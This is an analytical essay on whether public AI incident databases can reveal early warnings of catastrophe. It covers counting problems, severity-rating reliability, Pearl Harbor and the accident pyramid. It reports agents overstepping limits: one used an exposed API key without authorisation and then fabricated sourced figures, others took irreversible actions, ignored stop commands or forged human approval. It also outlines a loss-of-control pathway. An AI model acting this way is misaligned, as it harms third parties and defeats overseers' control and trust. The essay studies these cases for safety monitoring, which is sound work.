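# Finding precursors of catastrophe in AI incident reports

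## AI incidents, near misses and precursors

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system reportedly caused harm. Several organisations keep public collections of such events, and the collections are growing fast. Most entries concern familiar harms, such as fraud, faked images, legal filings with invented citations or a false note in a medical record. Engineers in older hazardous industries study small events partly because a few of them show how a large accident could begin. The question is whether people can use AI incident reports in the same way, and how they would have to sort the reports to find those few.

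Two reports from 2026 show the difficulty. In September the AI Incident Database logged the case of a man in Vero Beach, Florida, whom police had arrested for allegedly using AI "nudification" tools to make and circulate sexual images of a former neighbour. Police said he had done the same to other women and feared there were more victims. In the same month OpenAI published six cases of misbehaviour by its own models. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes one that began with a routine question about earnings figures in a California county. The model found an exposed API key (a credential that lets software use an online service) and used it without authorisation. When it still could not get the figures, it made some up and presented them as data from the requested source.

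The Florida case clearly did more damage. The user in the OpenAI case got some false numbers, and nothing in the account suggests greater harm. But the OpenAI case may well look more like the start of something much worse, because an AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as producing text) lacked the access it needed and used someone else's without permission. The usual vocabulary does not distinguish well between how much harm an incident caused and how much it looks like a precursor to something worse.

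### What the databases count

Three general collections of AI incidents appear repeatedly in the research literature, and all three depend on someone first making the event public. The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). Its human editors write one short record for each event and attach the public documents behind it, which are news articles, court filings, regulators' notices and occasionally social media posts. Anyone may submit a report. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the database when it held over 750 incidents, supported by more than 3,000 reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which draws on reputable news media. The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository is an independent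 project that Charlie Pownall began in 2019. It also accepts submissions from the public.

Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether to include events that caused no harm. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) uses "incident" only for actual harm and calls a potential danger a "hazard". The harm may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and the AI system may lead to it directly or indirectly. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* describes a hazard as an event in which the development or use of an AI system is potentially harmful. The OECD's website now lists its collection as the "AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor", so the collection includes hazards but names them separately from incidents.

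The AIID's editors count "near harm" as a kind of incident. AIAAIC's definition also includes events that could cause harm, although it requires the event to be sudden, become public and take the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, list the disagreement over whether such events count as incidents among the field's unsolved problems, and legislators have drawn the line in still other places. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a broad working definition that covers both harm events and near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

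If near harm meant any event that could have caused harm, almost any software error would qualify. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) limits the term to cases where a chain of events could readily have ended in harm and an outside factor stopped it. A built-in safeguard that worked as designed does not count as an outside factor. So the database's editors record near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. A voice-cloning scam that a bank employee interrupts just before the victim sends the money is also near harm. Under the OECD's terms, the same scam would be a hazard, at least if the victim came to no other harm.

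This rule is reasonable for a collection concerned with harm to the public, but it is less suited to the search for early warnings. If an agent tries to break out of its sandbox, the closed computing environment in which its developers run it, and the sandbox holds, the guide usually does not count that as near harm. By default, it also excludes model errors that stay inside testing and demonstrations of attacks that nobody has carried out in earnest. The AIID can record such material only as an "issue", its term for a harm that has yet to occur or to come to light. Paeth and colleagues describe issues as often "incidents waiting to happen", and they intend to align the category with the OECD's hazards. OpenAI's API-key case is hard to classify under these rules. An editor could treat the unauthorised use of somebody's credential as harm to property, or treat the whole episode as a model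 error with no consequence worth recording.

Even when coders have a rule for classifying incidents, they often lack the facts to apply it. In an early set of 100 coded incidents on the AI Incident Database's site, 41 had caused harm, 15 were near misses, and the coders could not tell which the other 44 were. Aviation and other mature high-risk fields have separate systems for collecting reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

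### Precursors

A precursor is an event that completes part of the sequence leading to a catastrophe, whether or not it did any harm itself. This definition is harder to apply than the others because the sequence has to be written down first. For example, loss of control is a state in which people can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what an AI system does. In a much simplified path to it, an agent might acquire access that nobody granted, use it beyond the bounds of its task, conceal what it has done, and keep operating somewhere its operators cannot reach. The API-key case completes the first step and arguably the second, while the Florida case completes none.

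Faked images could still be relevant to some catastrophes. If the feared event were a forged video of a head of state during a military crisis, easily made and convincing fakes would be part of the sequence. But an analyst would learn very little from one more set of faked nude images, because it is already well known that the tools exist and that people abuse them.

Near misses and precursors overlap, but they are not the same. The interrupted bank scam was moments from succeeding, but only one person would have lost money. A precursor may be several steps away from disaster and may itself do some harm. Dalmacija Danas' *AI sve češće ignorira naredbe i zaobilazi zaštitu* (2026), a Croatian report relaying the Guardian, describes a gym member in Australia whose personal AI agent, OpenClaw, removed another member from a waiting list, without its user's knowledge, to get the user a place in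 a morning class. The agent apologised afterwards but could not put the other person back on the list. The damage was trivial, but the agent had taken an unauthorised and irreversible action against a stranger.

The Loss of Control Observatory, a British-funded project that gathers accounts of AI misbehaviour from the social network X, collected that case and many like it. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports more than 300 in July 2026 alone. Despite its name, the Observatory counts cases with clear evidence of deceptive or manipulative behaviour, and most of them did no serious harm. In some, models imitated their users' writing style to give themselves the human approval that the rules required. A model that forges approval has defeated one of the checks meant to keep it under human control, though it has not fully escaped that control.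 Such reports are therefore candidates for precursors, and somebody still has to read each one to find out whether it is one.

### The five steps from event to action

Before anybody acts on an event, a report of it has to pass through five steps: collection, counting, scoring, review and escalation.

An event is collected when someone notices it and records it where others can find it. OpenAI discovered the API-key case on 25 May 2026 and published it in September, so no outside database could have included it for more than three months. Automated monitoring inside companies also misses incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The number of unpublished incidents may be very large. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (2026), by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a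 persistent critic of the industry, relays an Axios report of tens of thousands of agent incidents at OpenAI and elsewhere, most with no known real-world harm.

Counting incidents requires deciding what makes one event. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to add a second newspaper story, or a later lawsuit, to the existing record instead of opening a new one. Merged collections follow this rule less strictly. Heute's *Wenn KI versagt*, an Austrian newspaper report, describes a new register that combines seven collections and opened with 25,824 records, several of which may describe the same event. A fault that repeats across thousands of users of one model is harder to count, and Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether it is one incident or many.

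The analyst then scores the reports to rank them. The score can measure realised harm, which is the damage an event did, or potential severity, which is the worst outcome it could plausibly have led to. The choice can reverse the order of the two reports from September 2026.

A reviewer reads the top-ranked reports, checks whether each account holds up and works out what stopped the event from going further. Reviewers cannot treat a database entry as an established finding, because the AIID's editors record allegations without ruling on every factual claim. Scoring and review together make up triage, which sorts reports so that investigators first read the few that need their attention. Sidhu and colleagues expect triage to get harder as systems grow, because a monitor that catches more also produces more alerts for its operators to check.

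Escalation means bringing the case to someone with the authority to act on it, whether by halting a deployment, repairing a safeguard or telling a regulator. A report can pass all four earlier steps and still have no effect if it never reaches such a person.

### Pearl Harbor and two explanations of a missed warning

Historians have argued for decades over which of these steps failed before Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941, killing 2,403 Americans. The attack came as a surprise even though the United States had broken Japan's diplomatic codes and was reading its messages.

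Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the US military, gave the most influential explanation of why Washington failed to anticipate the Japanese attack in *Pearl Harbor* (1962). She drew on information theory to separate signals, the evidence that points to the coming event, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading evidence around them. She argued that Washington had the relevant materials but missed the attack "because of a plethora of irrelevant ones". The evidence was spread across several agencies. Some was lost among indications of a Japanese move southward or into Siberia, bureaucracy delayed some, and secrecy kept some from the people who needed it. The book's foreword also warns of "a routine obsession with a few dangers that may be familiar rather than likely". Anyone who scores new reports by their resemblance to known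 harms should take this warning seriously.

She also argued that a signal looks clear after the event because everyone knows what it was a signal of. In a passage that the History News Network quotes, she wrote that beforehand there was "a good deal of evidence available to support all the wrong interpretations". After an AI disaster, an investigator who searches the old reports will almost certainly find some that look like precursors, but that would be little evidence that anyone could have picked them out in time.

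David Kahn, the historian of codebreaking, thought her explanation wrong. In a May 1982 review of two books on the attack for The New York Review of Books, he called the failure "one not of analysis, but of collection". He granted that there had been noise. Between 1 August and 6 December 1941, American codebreakers deciphered 59 Japanese ship-movement messages about the Philippines and 23 about the Panama Canal, against 20 about Pearl Harbor. He also granted that the intercepts pointed to a break in relations and probably to war. But he argued that nobody could have predicted a Sunday-morning raid on one particular base from a general expectation of war, because no intercept mentioned such a raid. Japanese officials hand-carried every message that named the target, and the attacking ships signalled to one another only by flag and lamp. Kahn wrote that to predict the raid, the United States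 would have needed spies in Tokyo, regular reconnaissance flights over the Japanese fleet and listening posts on ships close to Japan, all in place years earlier.

Kahn seems right that nobody could have predicted the raid from the files. But an alert requires much less than a prediction, and his essay contains several weaker warnings that officials did not follow up. In September 1941 American officials knew that the Japanese had divided Pearl Harbor into five areas to report ship positions more precisely, but they did not tell Admiral Kimmel, who commanded the fleet. In late November General Short, the Army commander in Hawaii, replied to a warning of possible hostilities that he had prepared against sabotage, and Washington did not tell him that this was not enough. On the morning of the raid radar operators saw the aircraft coming, and their lieutenant told them not to worry. In each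 case the Americans had already collected the information but failed to review it properly or escalate it. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) also complicates Kahn's case, because its model treats the Japanese fleet's radio silence as considerable information that analysts at the time misread.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If Wohlstetter's explanation fits AI incident reporting, the warnings are already on file among the fraud cases and faked images, and the money should go into better scoring, more reviewers and a shorter path to someone who can act. Gathering more reports of the same kind would add noise and make the warnings harder to find. If Kahn's explanation fits, the decisive evidence is in company logs and internal tests that never become reports, so no ranking of the public databases will find it. The remedy is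 then to collect what developers now keep to themselves, including the attempts that their safeguards stopped.

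## What rising AI incident counts measure

The number of AI incidents recorded in public databases is growing fast. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the AI Incident Database (AIID) recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The yearly number had stayed under 100 until 2022. The OECD's monitor finds far more incidents. It recorded 435 in January 2026, its highest month, when its six-month average was 326 a month.

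The difference comes largely from how the two organisations collect incidents. The AIID's editors read each submission and judge whether AI played a large enough part in the event. Stanford HAI uses the resulting records as its main source, but warns that the process is slow and favours English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD uses software to search news stories in many languages and decide which describe an incident.

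Both collections kept growing through 2026. The AIID numbers every incident, so the numbers show how fast its editors add entries. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, listed 148 new incidents for May to July 2026. His earlier roundups listed 101 for August to October 2025, 108 for November to January and 109 for February to April. By mid-November 2026, the newest entry on the AIID site was Incident 1828, 210 past the last one in the May-to-July batch. In a little over a year, the editors had gone from adding about 34 incidents a month to about 60.

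The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,027 entries at the same date. That total includes hazards, which the monthly figure of 435 excludes. The total can also fall as well as rise. It dropped from about 17,629 when the newest entry was dated 14 September 2026 to about 17,048 when the newest entry was dated 16 September. The site gives no reason for the loss of nearly 600 entries, but the software may have merged some that it had earlier kept apart.

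### Why one year has several totals

In January 2026, researchers at Cybernews, a cybersecurity news site, counted 346 AIID incidents for 2025. According to their breakdown, reported by the Indian technology magazine Voice&Data, 179 of these involved deepfakes, meaning synthetic voices, videos or images that impersonate a person. Of the 132 fraud cases, 107 depended on deepfakes. In one, a woman in Florida lost $15,000 to scammers who had copied her daughter's voice.

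Stanford HAI's total for the same year, from the same database, is 16 higher, most likely because the AIID's editors added more 2025 events after Cybernews finished counting. Stanford HAI notes that the editors continually update the totals, including those for past years, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) gives the same warning.

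Late entries are common enough to affect measured growth. Of the 148 incidents in Atherton's May-to-July batch, at least 37 are dated 2025 and at least four are dated 2024. If Stanford HAI took its count early in 2026, before the editors added that batch, the 37 late entries alone would raise the 2025 total to about 400. Growth from 2024 to 2025 would then rise from 1.55-fold to about 1.7-fold, solely because incidents were added late.

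Incident counts are always least complete for the most recent months, which is a problem for anyone who wants an early warning. Atherton mentions that several noteworthy developments involving AI agents came near the end of July 2026, and that he processed them too late for the roundup.

### Four factors behind a count

Any published count is the product of four quantities:

incidents counted = exposure × incidents per use × chance of publication × chance of entry

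Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened. Incidents per use is the rate at which that use produces incidents, and it is what most people mean when they ask whether AI is becoming more dangerous. The chance of publication is the share of incidents that reach the press, a court record or another public document. The chance of entry is the share of published incidents that somebody records in the database.

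Exposure rises when more people use AI, when each person uses it more, and when companies deploy it in new places, as when a robotaxi service expands to another city. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* attributes the rising totals mainly to greater exposure.

Better safeguards lower the number of incidents per use, while cheaper and more convincing tools can raise it because fraudsters who once failed may now succeed. Booth (2026) observed in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, an analysis for TIME, that deepfake incidents grew while deepfakes rapidly improved in quality and became easier to access.

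Atherton told Booth that the rise in incident counts partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI, and that reporters cover only some incidents. Some kinds of failure are also far more visible than others. When a lawyer files a brief with invented citations, opposing counsel and the judge have good reason to point it out in the public record. A fraud victim may tell nobody, and a company whose agent misbehaves internally need not disclose it.

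According to the OECD's site, AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention, but coverage of AI in general has grown faster, so incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. One would expect this if part of the rise in incident counts came from newsrooms writing more about AI. The falling share doesn't prove that explanation, since a great deal of AI news is about products and investment and has nothing to do with harm.

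Whether an incident is recorded depends on volunteers and on what the editors choose to look into. After reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched the local press, then looked for earlier incidents that foreign media had ignored. At least 15 of the 148 incidents in his batch came from Kosovo, including 14 of the 25 he grouped under political influence. His search improved the record but made the trend harder to interpret, and he warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a country.

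The incident count can rise while the risk per use falls. The AIID's count rose 1.55-fold from 2024 to 2025. ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot, grew at least 1.6-fold between March and October 2025, from 500 million weekly users to over 800 million. If exposure grew 1.6-fold, the product of the other three factors must have fallen by about 3%, because 1.55 / 1.6 is 0.97. If the chances of publication and entry had also stayed the same, the risk per use would have fallen by about 3%.

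But nothing shows that they stayed the same. The table gives three sets of multipliers for the change from 2024 to 2025. All the numbers except the growth in exposure are invented, but every row fits the recorded rise.

| Case | Exposure | Incidents per use | Chance of publication | Chance of entry | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk per use flat | 1.6 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.55 |
| Risk per use up by half | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.81 | 1.56 |
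| Risk per use down 40% | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.25 | 1.56 |

The middle row could describe a year in which reporters lost interest in deepfake scams and editors fell behind. The bottom row could describe a year in which newsrooms looked harder for AI stories and editors searched old archives. Both are plausible, and the total alone is not enough to distinguish them.

The example also understates the growth in exposure, because the user figures cover only seven months. If users had grown at the same pace for twelve months, exposure would have grown about 2.2-fold, and the other three factors together would have had to shrink by about 30% to produce the same count.

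A more serious objection is that ChatGPT's user count is the wrong measure of exposure for most of the database. Cybernews found ChatGPT named in only 35 of the 346 incidents for 2025, and Grok, Claude and Gemini in 11 each. Most entries named no system. The right measure for robotaxis would be miles driven. For deepfake scams it might be the number of people who saw a fake, and for AI agents the number of tasks they attempted. Companies hold most of these figures and publish few, so calculating a sound incident rate would require data that no incident database collects.

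Surveys do not depend on press coverage. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey asked business leaders in several regions, though not in China, about AI incidents in their own organisations. The share reporting any incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, while the share with only one or two fell from 42% to 29%. This would be consistent with heavy users relying on AI even more, but the survey does not measure use either, and it depends on managers noticing incidents and admitting to them.

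Simon Mylius, a researcher who works with the AIID's data, told Booth he was helping to develop a framework that borrows from disease surveillance. Epidemiologists have long faced the same problem, because recorded cases of a disease rise when doctors test more people, even if no more people are ill. They often correct for this by counting the tests. AI incidents have no obvious equivalent, because nobody records how many events journalists looked at and dropped.

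The missing denominator matters less for some questions. The first report of an agent forging its own approvals shows that this can happen, even if nobody knows how often. The four factors mislead most when someone uses the total to judge how close a catastrophe is, for example by arguing that one must be closer because fraud cases have doubled. That argument also assumes that small and large harms rise together.

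### What the databases treat as one event

The count also depends on how editors divide events into entries. Some AIID entries cover one victim and others cover thousands. Incident 1482 is an extortion call that reportedly used a cloned voice of a Washington man's daughter to get $13,000. Incident 1824 is a Taiwanese romance-scam ring that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people. Another single entry covers more than 8,000 users whom Discord's moderation system reportedly banned by mistake.

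Editors sometimes create separate entries for events that another person might combine. Two delivery robots from different companies crashed into bus shelters in Chicago two days apart, and each crash has its own entry. Two sets of fake airport videos from Kosovo also have separate entries, one showing diaspora voters supporting the politician Albin Kurti and the other showing them opposing him. Each of these decisions is defensible, but a total made up of such entries does not grow in proportion to the number of victims or failures.

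Counting harmful outputs can give a far larger number than counting incidents. From late December 2025, xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real women and minors. Booth cites an estimate of 6,700 an hour. At that rate, Grok would make about 160,000 in a day, roughly a hundred times the number of incidents the AIID had ever recorded.

As the number of articles grows, software takes over matching each one to the right event. It usually converts each article into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects, and groups articles whose embeddings are closer together than a chosen threshold. A loose threshold may merge two unrelated voice-cloning scams from the same week into one event, while a tight one may split reports of a crime and its trial into two. In 2022, contributors to the AI Incident Database were already writing about using AI to connect incidents.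 The OECD relies on automation throughout, drawing its articles from Event Registry, a news-collection service, and grouping those that cover the same event.

Either error can hide a precursor. If the software merges too much, a later article explaining how an agent got past its restrictions may get lost in an entry about a minor nuisance. If it merges too little, several appearances of the same fault look unrelated, and a reviewer who sees only one has no reason to worry.

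Some of the OECD's entries don't describe a specific event. For example, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* is an entry for a news story about the Loss of Control Observatory's monthly total. The OECD's software counted the story itself as an incident, with a machine-written explanation that the article describes "multiple realized harms". If the OECD's monitor already had entries for any of the cases in the Observatory's total, it has counted them twice.

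The OECD's monitor has also counted news stories that don't clearly describe a new AI incident. Its entry *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025) is for a story about near-900% growth in the volume of deepfakes. In November 2026 the monitor logged as an incident a lawsuit that several advocacy groups had brought against AI companies over earlier cyberattacks and other harms. It also logged a study of how often chatbots recommend fake shops, and a Microsoft outage that the company denied AI had caused. The entries it classes as hazards are broader still, and include a warning by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton about superintelligence, a survey by the US Federal Reserve and an Indian contract for surveillance satellites.

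The OECD labels its monitor a beta version and accurately calls it an "automated media discourse monitor". Its total can rise whenever newspapers report a researcher's alarming statistic about AI incidents, which is a problem for anyone who reads the total as a measure of danger.

### What the entries describe

The best breakdown of the AIID's contents comes from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to classify the database's entries. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that 1,600 have been classified. Most of the recent growth comes from people deliberately misusing AI. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* attributes 35% of all incidents to malicious actors, but 57% of those reported in 2025. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up 329 of the 426 incidents in that group. Failures and limitations of the AI systems themselves are the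 second-largest category, at 22% of all incidents.

The types of system involved have shifted in the same way. Booth writes that self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and content-moderation software were among the systems that appeared most often in reports before 2023, and that incidents involving deepfake video have since outnumbered those involving all three combined. On the tracker's timeline, the MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that generators of video, voice and images now account for about half of reported incidents. It also finds that the proportion of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025.

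The falling share of system failures does not show that AI systems fail less often than they did. The number of failures may have grown even as their share fell, because fraud cases grew so fast that they reduced the share of almost every other kind of incident. Shares also depend on what gets published. If newspapers find cloned celebrities more interesting than faulty scheduling programs, incidents involving cloned celebrities will make up more of the database.

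The tracker assigns only 2% of incidents to the period before a system's release. That figure is bound to be low, because the AIID by default excludes errors that stay inside testing, and because companies learn of most pre-release failures first and may publish none of them. But many of the failures most useful in a search for precursors would happen in that period, when developers are testing a new model whose behaviour they do not yet know.

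There is also little material on AI agents. Atherton sorted the 148 incidents of May to July 2026 into ten categories, the largest of which were scams and impersonation (27) and political influence (25). The category for agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse had 11, and people were responsible for several of those. Google alleged, for instance, that a criminal group had used its Gemini model to build phishing sites. The same category includes an OpenClaw agent that reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, despite her commands to stop. Readers have to open the entries to learn that the OpenClaw case is relevant to control over AI systems, while the Gemini case has almost no bearing on it.

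### How the MIT tracker rates severity

If counts cannot show whether danger is rising, severity ratings might at least put the worst cases first. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how the tracker produces these ratings by calling a language model twice for each incident. In the first call, the model summarises the reports, lists the harms they describe and assigns the incident to a type of risk. In the second, it rates the severity of each listed harm. Mylius kept the original reports out of the second call because the commentary in them had led to wrong ratings.

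The model rated ten kinds of harm: bodily injury, financial loss, toxic content, unequal treatment of different groups, and harm to property, infrastructure, the environment, privacy, civil rights or democratic norms. The tracker's list has since grown to 13. Each score runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*. Mylius does not claim that a 3 for privacy is as bad as a 3 for physical harm. His early spot checks suggested that in about one incident in five, the model's severity rating was one or two points away from the one a human would give.

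The project published its first proper test in the *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2026). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each read the raw reports of the same 10 incidents, one from each of seven risk domains and one more from each of the three most common domains. They followed the same instructions as the language model and could not look anything up. They rated every incident on the ten kinds of harm, the risk tiers of the European Union's AI Act, and three further classifications. They then discussed their differences and agreed on an answer for each rating, which became the benchmark for the models.

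The team measured agreement on severity with weighted kappa, which compares two raters on an ordered scale:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The team used a version of kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of the gap between the ratings, so a 1 against a 4 counts nine times as much as a 2 against a 3. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The two experts reached 0.31 on harm severity, so their weighted disagreement was 69% of what chance would have produced. That is "fair" on the conventional scale for interpreting kappa. They agreed more on the EU's risk tiers, with a kappa of 0.56, which is "moderate".

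The low figure may understate how closely the experts agreed. Few incidents cause all ten kinds of harm, so most of the experts' 100 pairs of severity ratings were probably a 1 against a 1. When raters give nearly everything the same score, they agree often by chance alone, and kappa discounts that agreement. Suppose two raters use only the scores 1 and 3. In 87 cases out of 100 both choose 1, in three cases both choose 3, and in the other ten they differ, five times in each direction. They agree 90% of the time, but each gave a 3 in only eight cases, so chance would produce about 14.7 disagreements in 100. Kappa is therefore 1 − 10 ÷ 14.7, or 0.32.

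For triage, though, kappa is the less misleading measure, because agreement that a deepfake scam did no environmental damage doesn't help reviewers decide which cases to read. In the example, at least one rater saw real harm in 13 cases, but both saw it in only three. If reviewers read only the cases that one expert marks as harmful, the choice of expert would change much of what they read.

The team tested eight models against this modest standard, including Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using at the time. Several met or passed the experts' level on harm severity without any change to their instructions, most clearly Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The EU's risk tiers were much harder. Four models scored below zero, which means they matched the experts' agreed answers less often than expected by chance. The team then had Anthropic's Opus 4.6 read the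 models' reasoning and propose clarifications to the instructions. With five of these added, Opus 4.6 equalled or beat the experts' level on all five classifications.

The team also ran each model three times on the same incident. Opus 4.6 gave the same answer most often, 94% of the time on average. Haiku 4.5, one of the best on severity, was the least consistent at 69%. Inconsistency is a particular problem for a ranked list, because an incident near the cut-off may reach a reviewer on one run but not on the next.

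Ten incidents and two reviewers seem too few to support the MIT team's conclusion that the method is about as accurate as human experts and good enough to extend, although the team calls the study a pilot and plans a larger one. On the classifications with a single rating for each incident, one changed answer moves the match rate by ten percentage points. The 100 severity ratings are less informative than 100 independent ratings, because each incident has ten of them and a vague report will make several of them unreliable. The team also improved the instructions for the EU tiers on the same 10 incidents it used to judge them, and it plans to reserve new incidents for the next test.

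The comparison is also uneven, because the human figure measures how closely two people agreed before discussing their answers, while the model figure measures how closely a model agreed with the answer they reached together. Discussion removes slips and misreadings, so the settled answer should be easier to match than one person's first impression. A model could therefore exceed the human figure without being a better judge than either expert.

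The tracker's results over time need the same caution. MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that the number of incidents with moderate or high severity in several kinds of harm has risen every year since 2012 and almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. Malicious actors cause a growing share of these incidents. Booth puts the growth of all incidents at about 50% a year between 2022 and 2024, so serious incidents seem to have increased faster than the rest. MIT AI Risk Initiative's separate breakdown by type of harm shows that fewer incidents each year are rated negligible for toxic and malicious content. Only one incident in the set is rated above negligible for direct environmental damage.

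Part of this increase may well be real, because the tools for fraud and sexual abuse improved. But the number of severe incidents depends on the same four factors as the total. Fuller news coverage can also raise the ratings, because an article based on interviews with victims will mention kinds of harm that a short notice leaves out. The MIT team asks readers to treat the trends as indicative until further analysis confirms them.

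### Why a harmless precursor ranks low

Even if severity scores were perfectly reliable, a precursor that did no damage would rank low, because the tracker scores realised harm. Of the two cases from September 2026, the Florida case would probably score well above negligible for toxic content, privacy and civil rights, since a real woman suffered all three kinds of harm. In the API-key case, where one user received false numbers, a rater might give a 2 for privacy or property because of the borrowed credential, but would have little reason to go above 1 anywhere else.

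None of the ten original kinds of harm corresponds to loss of control. An agent that tries to leave its sandbox and fails therefore gets a 1 in every column, as does a chatbot that recommends a restaurant that has closed. Reading further down the list would not solve this, because the escape attempt is tied with a great many trivial errors. The tracker's two-step method discards even more information. The second call, which assigns the score, receives only the harms that the first call listed, so when no harm occurred it has nothing to rate and never receives the details that made the event alarming.

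The tracker's charts have a filter for incidents with severe or catastrophic harm, meaning a score of at least 4. This is useful to policymakers who want to know how AI is hurting people now, and Mylius built the tracker for them. But the filter would remove nearly all the incidents that could serve as early warnings.

Severity scales can give some weight to harm that did not happen. An older one, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology designed for the AI Incident Database, counts damage that "nearly occurred" as well as damage that did. Coders who used it rated 46 incidents negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate and six severe, and could not decide on 16. The scale would count the money the victim almost lost in the voice-cloning scam that a bank employee interrupted. It would add much less to the rating of the API-key case, because no serious harm was close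 to happening. That case was worrying because its first steps resembled those of something far larger.

A rating of potential severity would have to capture that resemblance, and the June pilot gives some reason to doubt that raters would agree on it. The two experts rated harms that had already happened, using the same reports and instructions, and their agreement was still only 0.31. Rating how bad an event could have become also requires a guess about what might have followed, which raters can't check against the report.

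## Whether many minor accidents predict a few severe ones

People who treat a rising count of AI incidents as a warning of catastrophe assume that small and large harms rise together. Workplace safety specialists have debated this assumption for more than ninety years. They usually draw it as an accident pyramid, with one severe accident at the top and many trivial ones underneath.

### Heinrich's ratio and Bird's revision

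Herbert William Heinrich was an assistant superintendent at the Travelers Insurance Company when he published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He estimated that out of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. He concluded that the minor injuries held the most valuable clues to what causes accidents. The idea appeals to factory managers because severe accidents are too rare at any one site to learn much from. Minor ones happen all the time, and managers could hope to prevent severe accidents by studying them.

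In 1969 Frank Bird, who also worked for an insurer, revised the ratio using about 1.7 million accident reports from almost 300 companies. His ratio was 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents that damaged property and 600 near misses for each major injury. A company that logged 1,000 events in total would expect about three major injuries on Heinrich's figures and between one and two on Bird's.

Other counts differ much more. British figures for the mid-1990s gave 207 major injuries, 1,402 injuries that kept someone off work for three days or more, and 2,754 minor injuries for each death. For accidents in confined spaces such as tanks and sewers, investigators in 1991 counted only 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death.

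### Three claims in one picture

The pyramid combines three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that the ratio of minor to severe accidents is stable, so a manager can work out the number of severe accidents from the number of minor ones. The second is the common-cause hypothesis, that minor and severe accidents have the same causes. The third is that reducing minor accidents will reduce severe ones.

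The ratio of minor to severe accidents can be stable even if the two share no causes. In a chain of warehouses, hand cuts and forklift deaths will both increase with hours worked, so the ratio between them may barely change from year to year. Giving the packers safer knives would reduce the cuts but not the forklift deaths.

Minor and severe accidents can also share causes when the ratio between them is unstable. A rotten scaffolding board may give way one metre or twenty metres above the ground. As the building goes up, a larger share of the falls will be fatal, even though the cause is the same.

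Even when minor and severe accidents share a cause, reducing the minor ones helps prevent severe ones only if the remedy deals with that cause. Suppose a machine has lost its guard. If the company hands out thick gloves, fewer workers will cut their fingers, but the machine can still take off an arm.

### What Heinrich counted

In *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011), Manuele, an experienced safety consultant, tried to examine the research behind the ratio but found that Heinrich's files had disappeared. Dan Petersen, who co-wrote a fifth edition of the book, told Manuele that he had relied entirely on the earlier editions. Manuele therefore had to compare the four editions that Heinrich published.

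Heinrich based his claim that unsafe acts by workers cause 88% of accidents on 75,000 cases, 12,000 from insurance claims and 63,000 from plant owners' records. Popular accounts often wrongly say that the ratio came from these cases. For the ratio, his first three editions mentioned only a "most interesting and absorbing study", and the fourth, in 1959, gave the number of cases as "over 5,000".

The size of that study makes the ratio hard to believe. If 300 of every 330 accidents caused no injury, more than 4,500 of the 5,000 cases must have injured nobody. Few companies in the 1920s would have kept records of such accidents. Heinrich himself admitted that there was little data on minor injuries, and even less on accidents without injury.

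He also changed his description of the 330 accidents without explaining why. In the first edition, he said they all had the same cause. In the second, he said they were of the same kind, and from the third edition onward he added that they involved the same person. Manuele gives the example of a construction worker who steps back into an unguarded opening on the tenth floor. Under Heinrich's later wording, the worker would have a ten-in-eleven chance of being unhurt.

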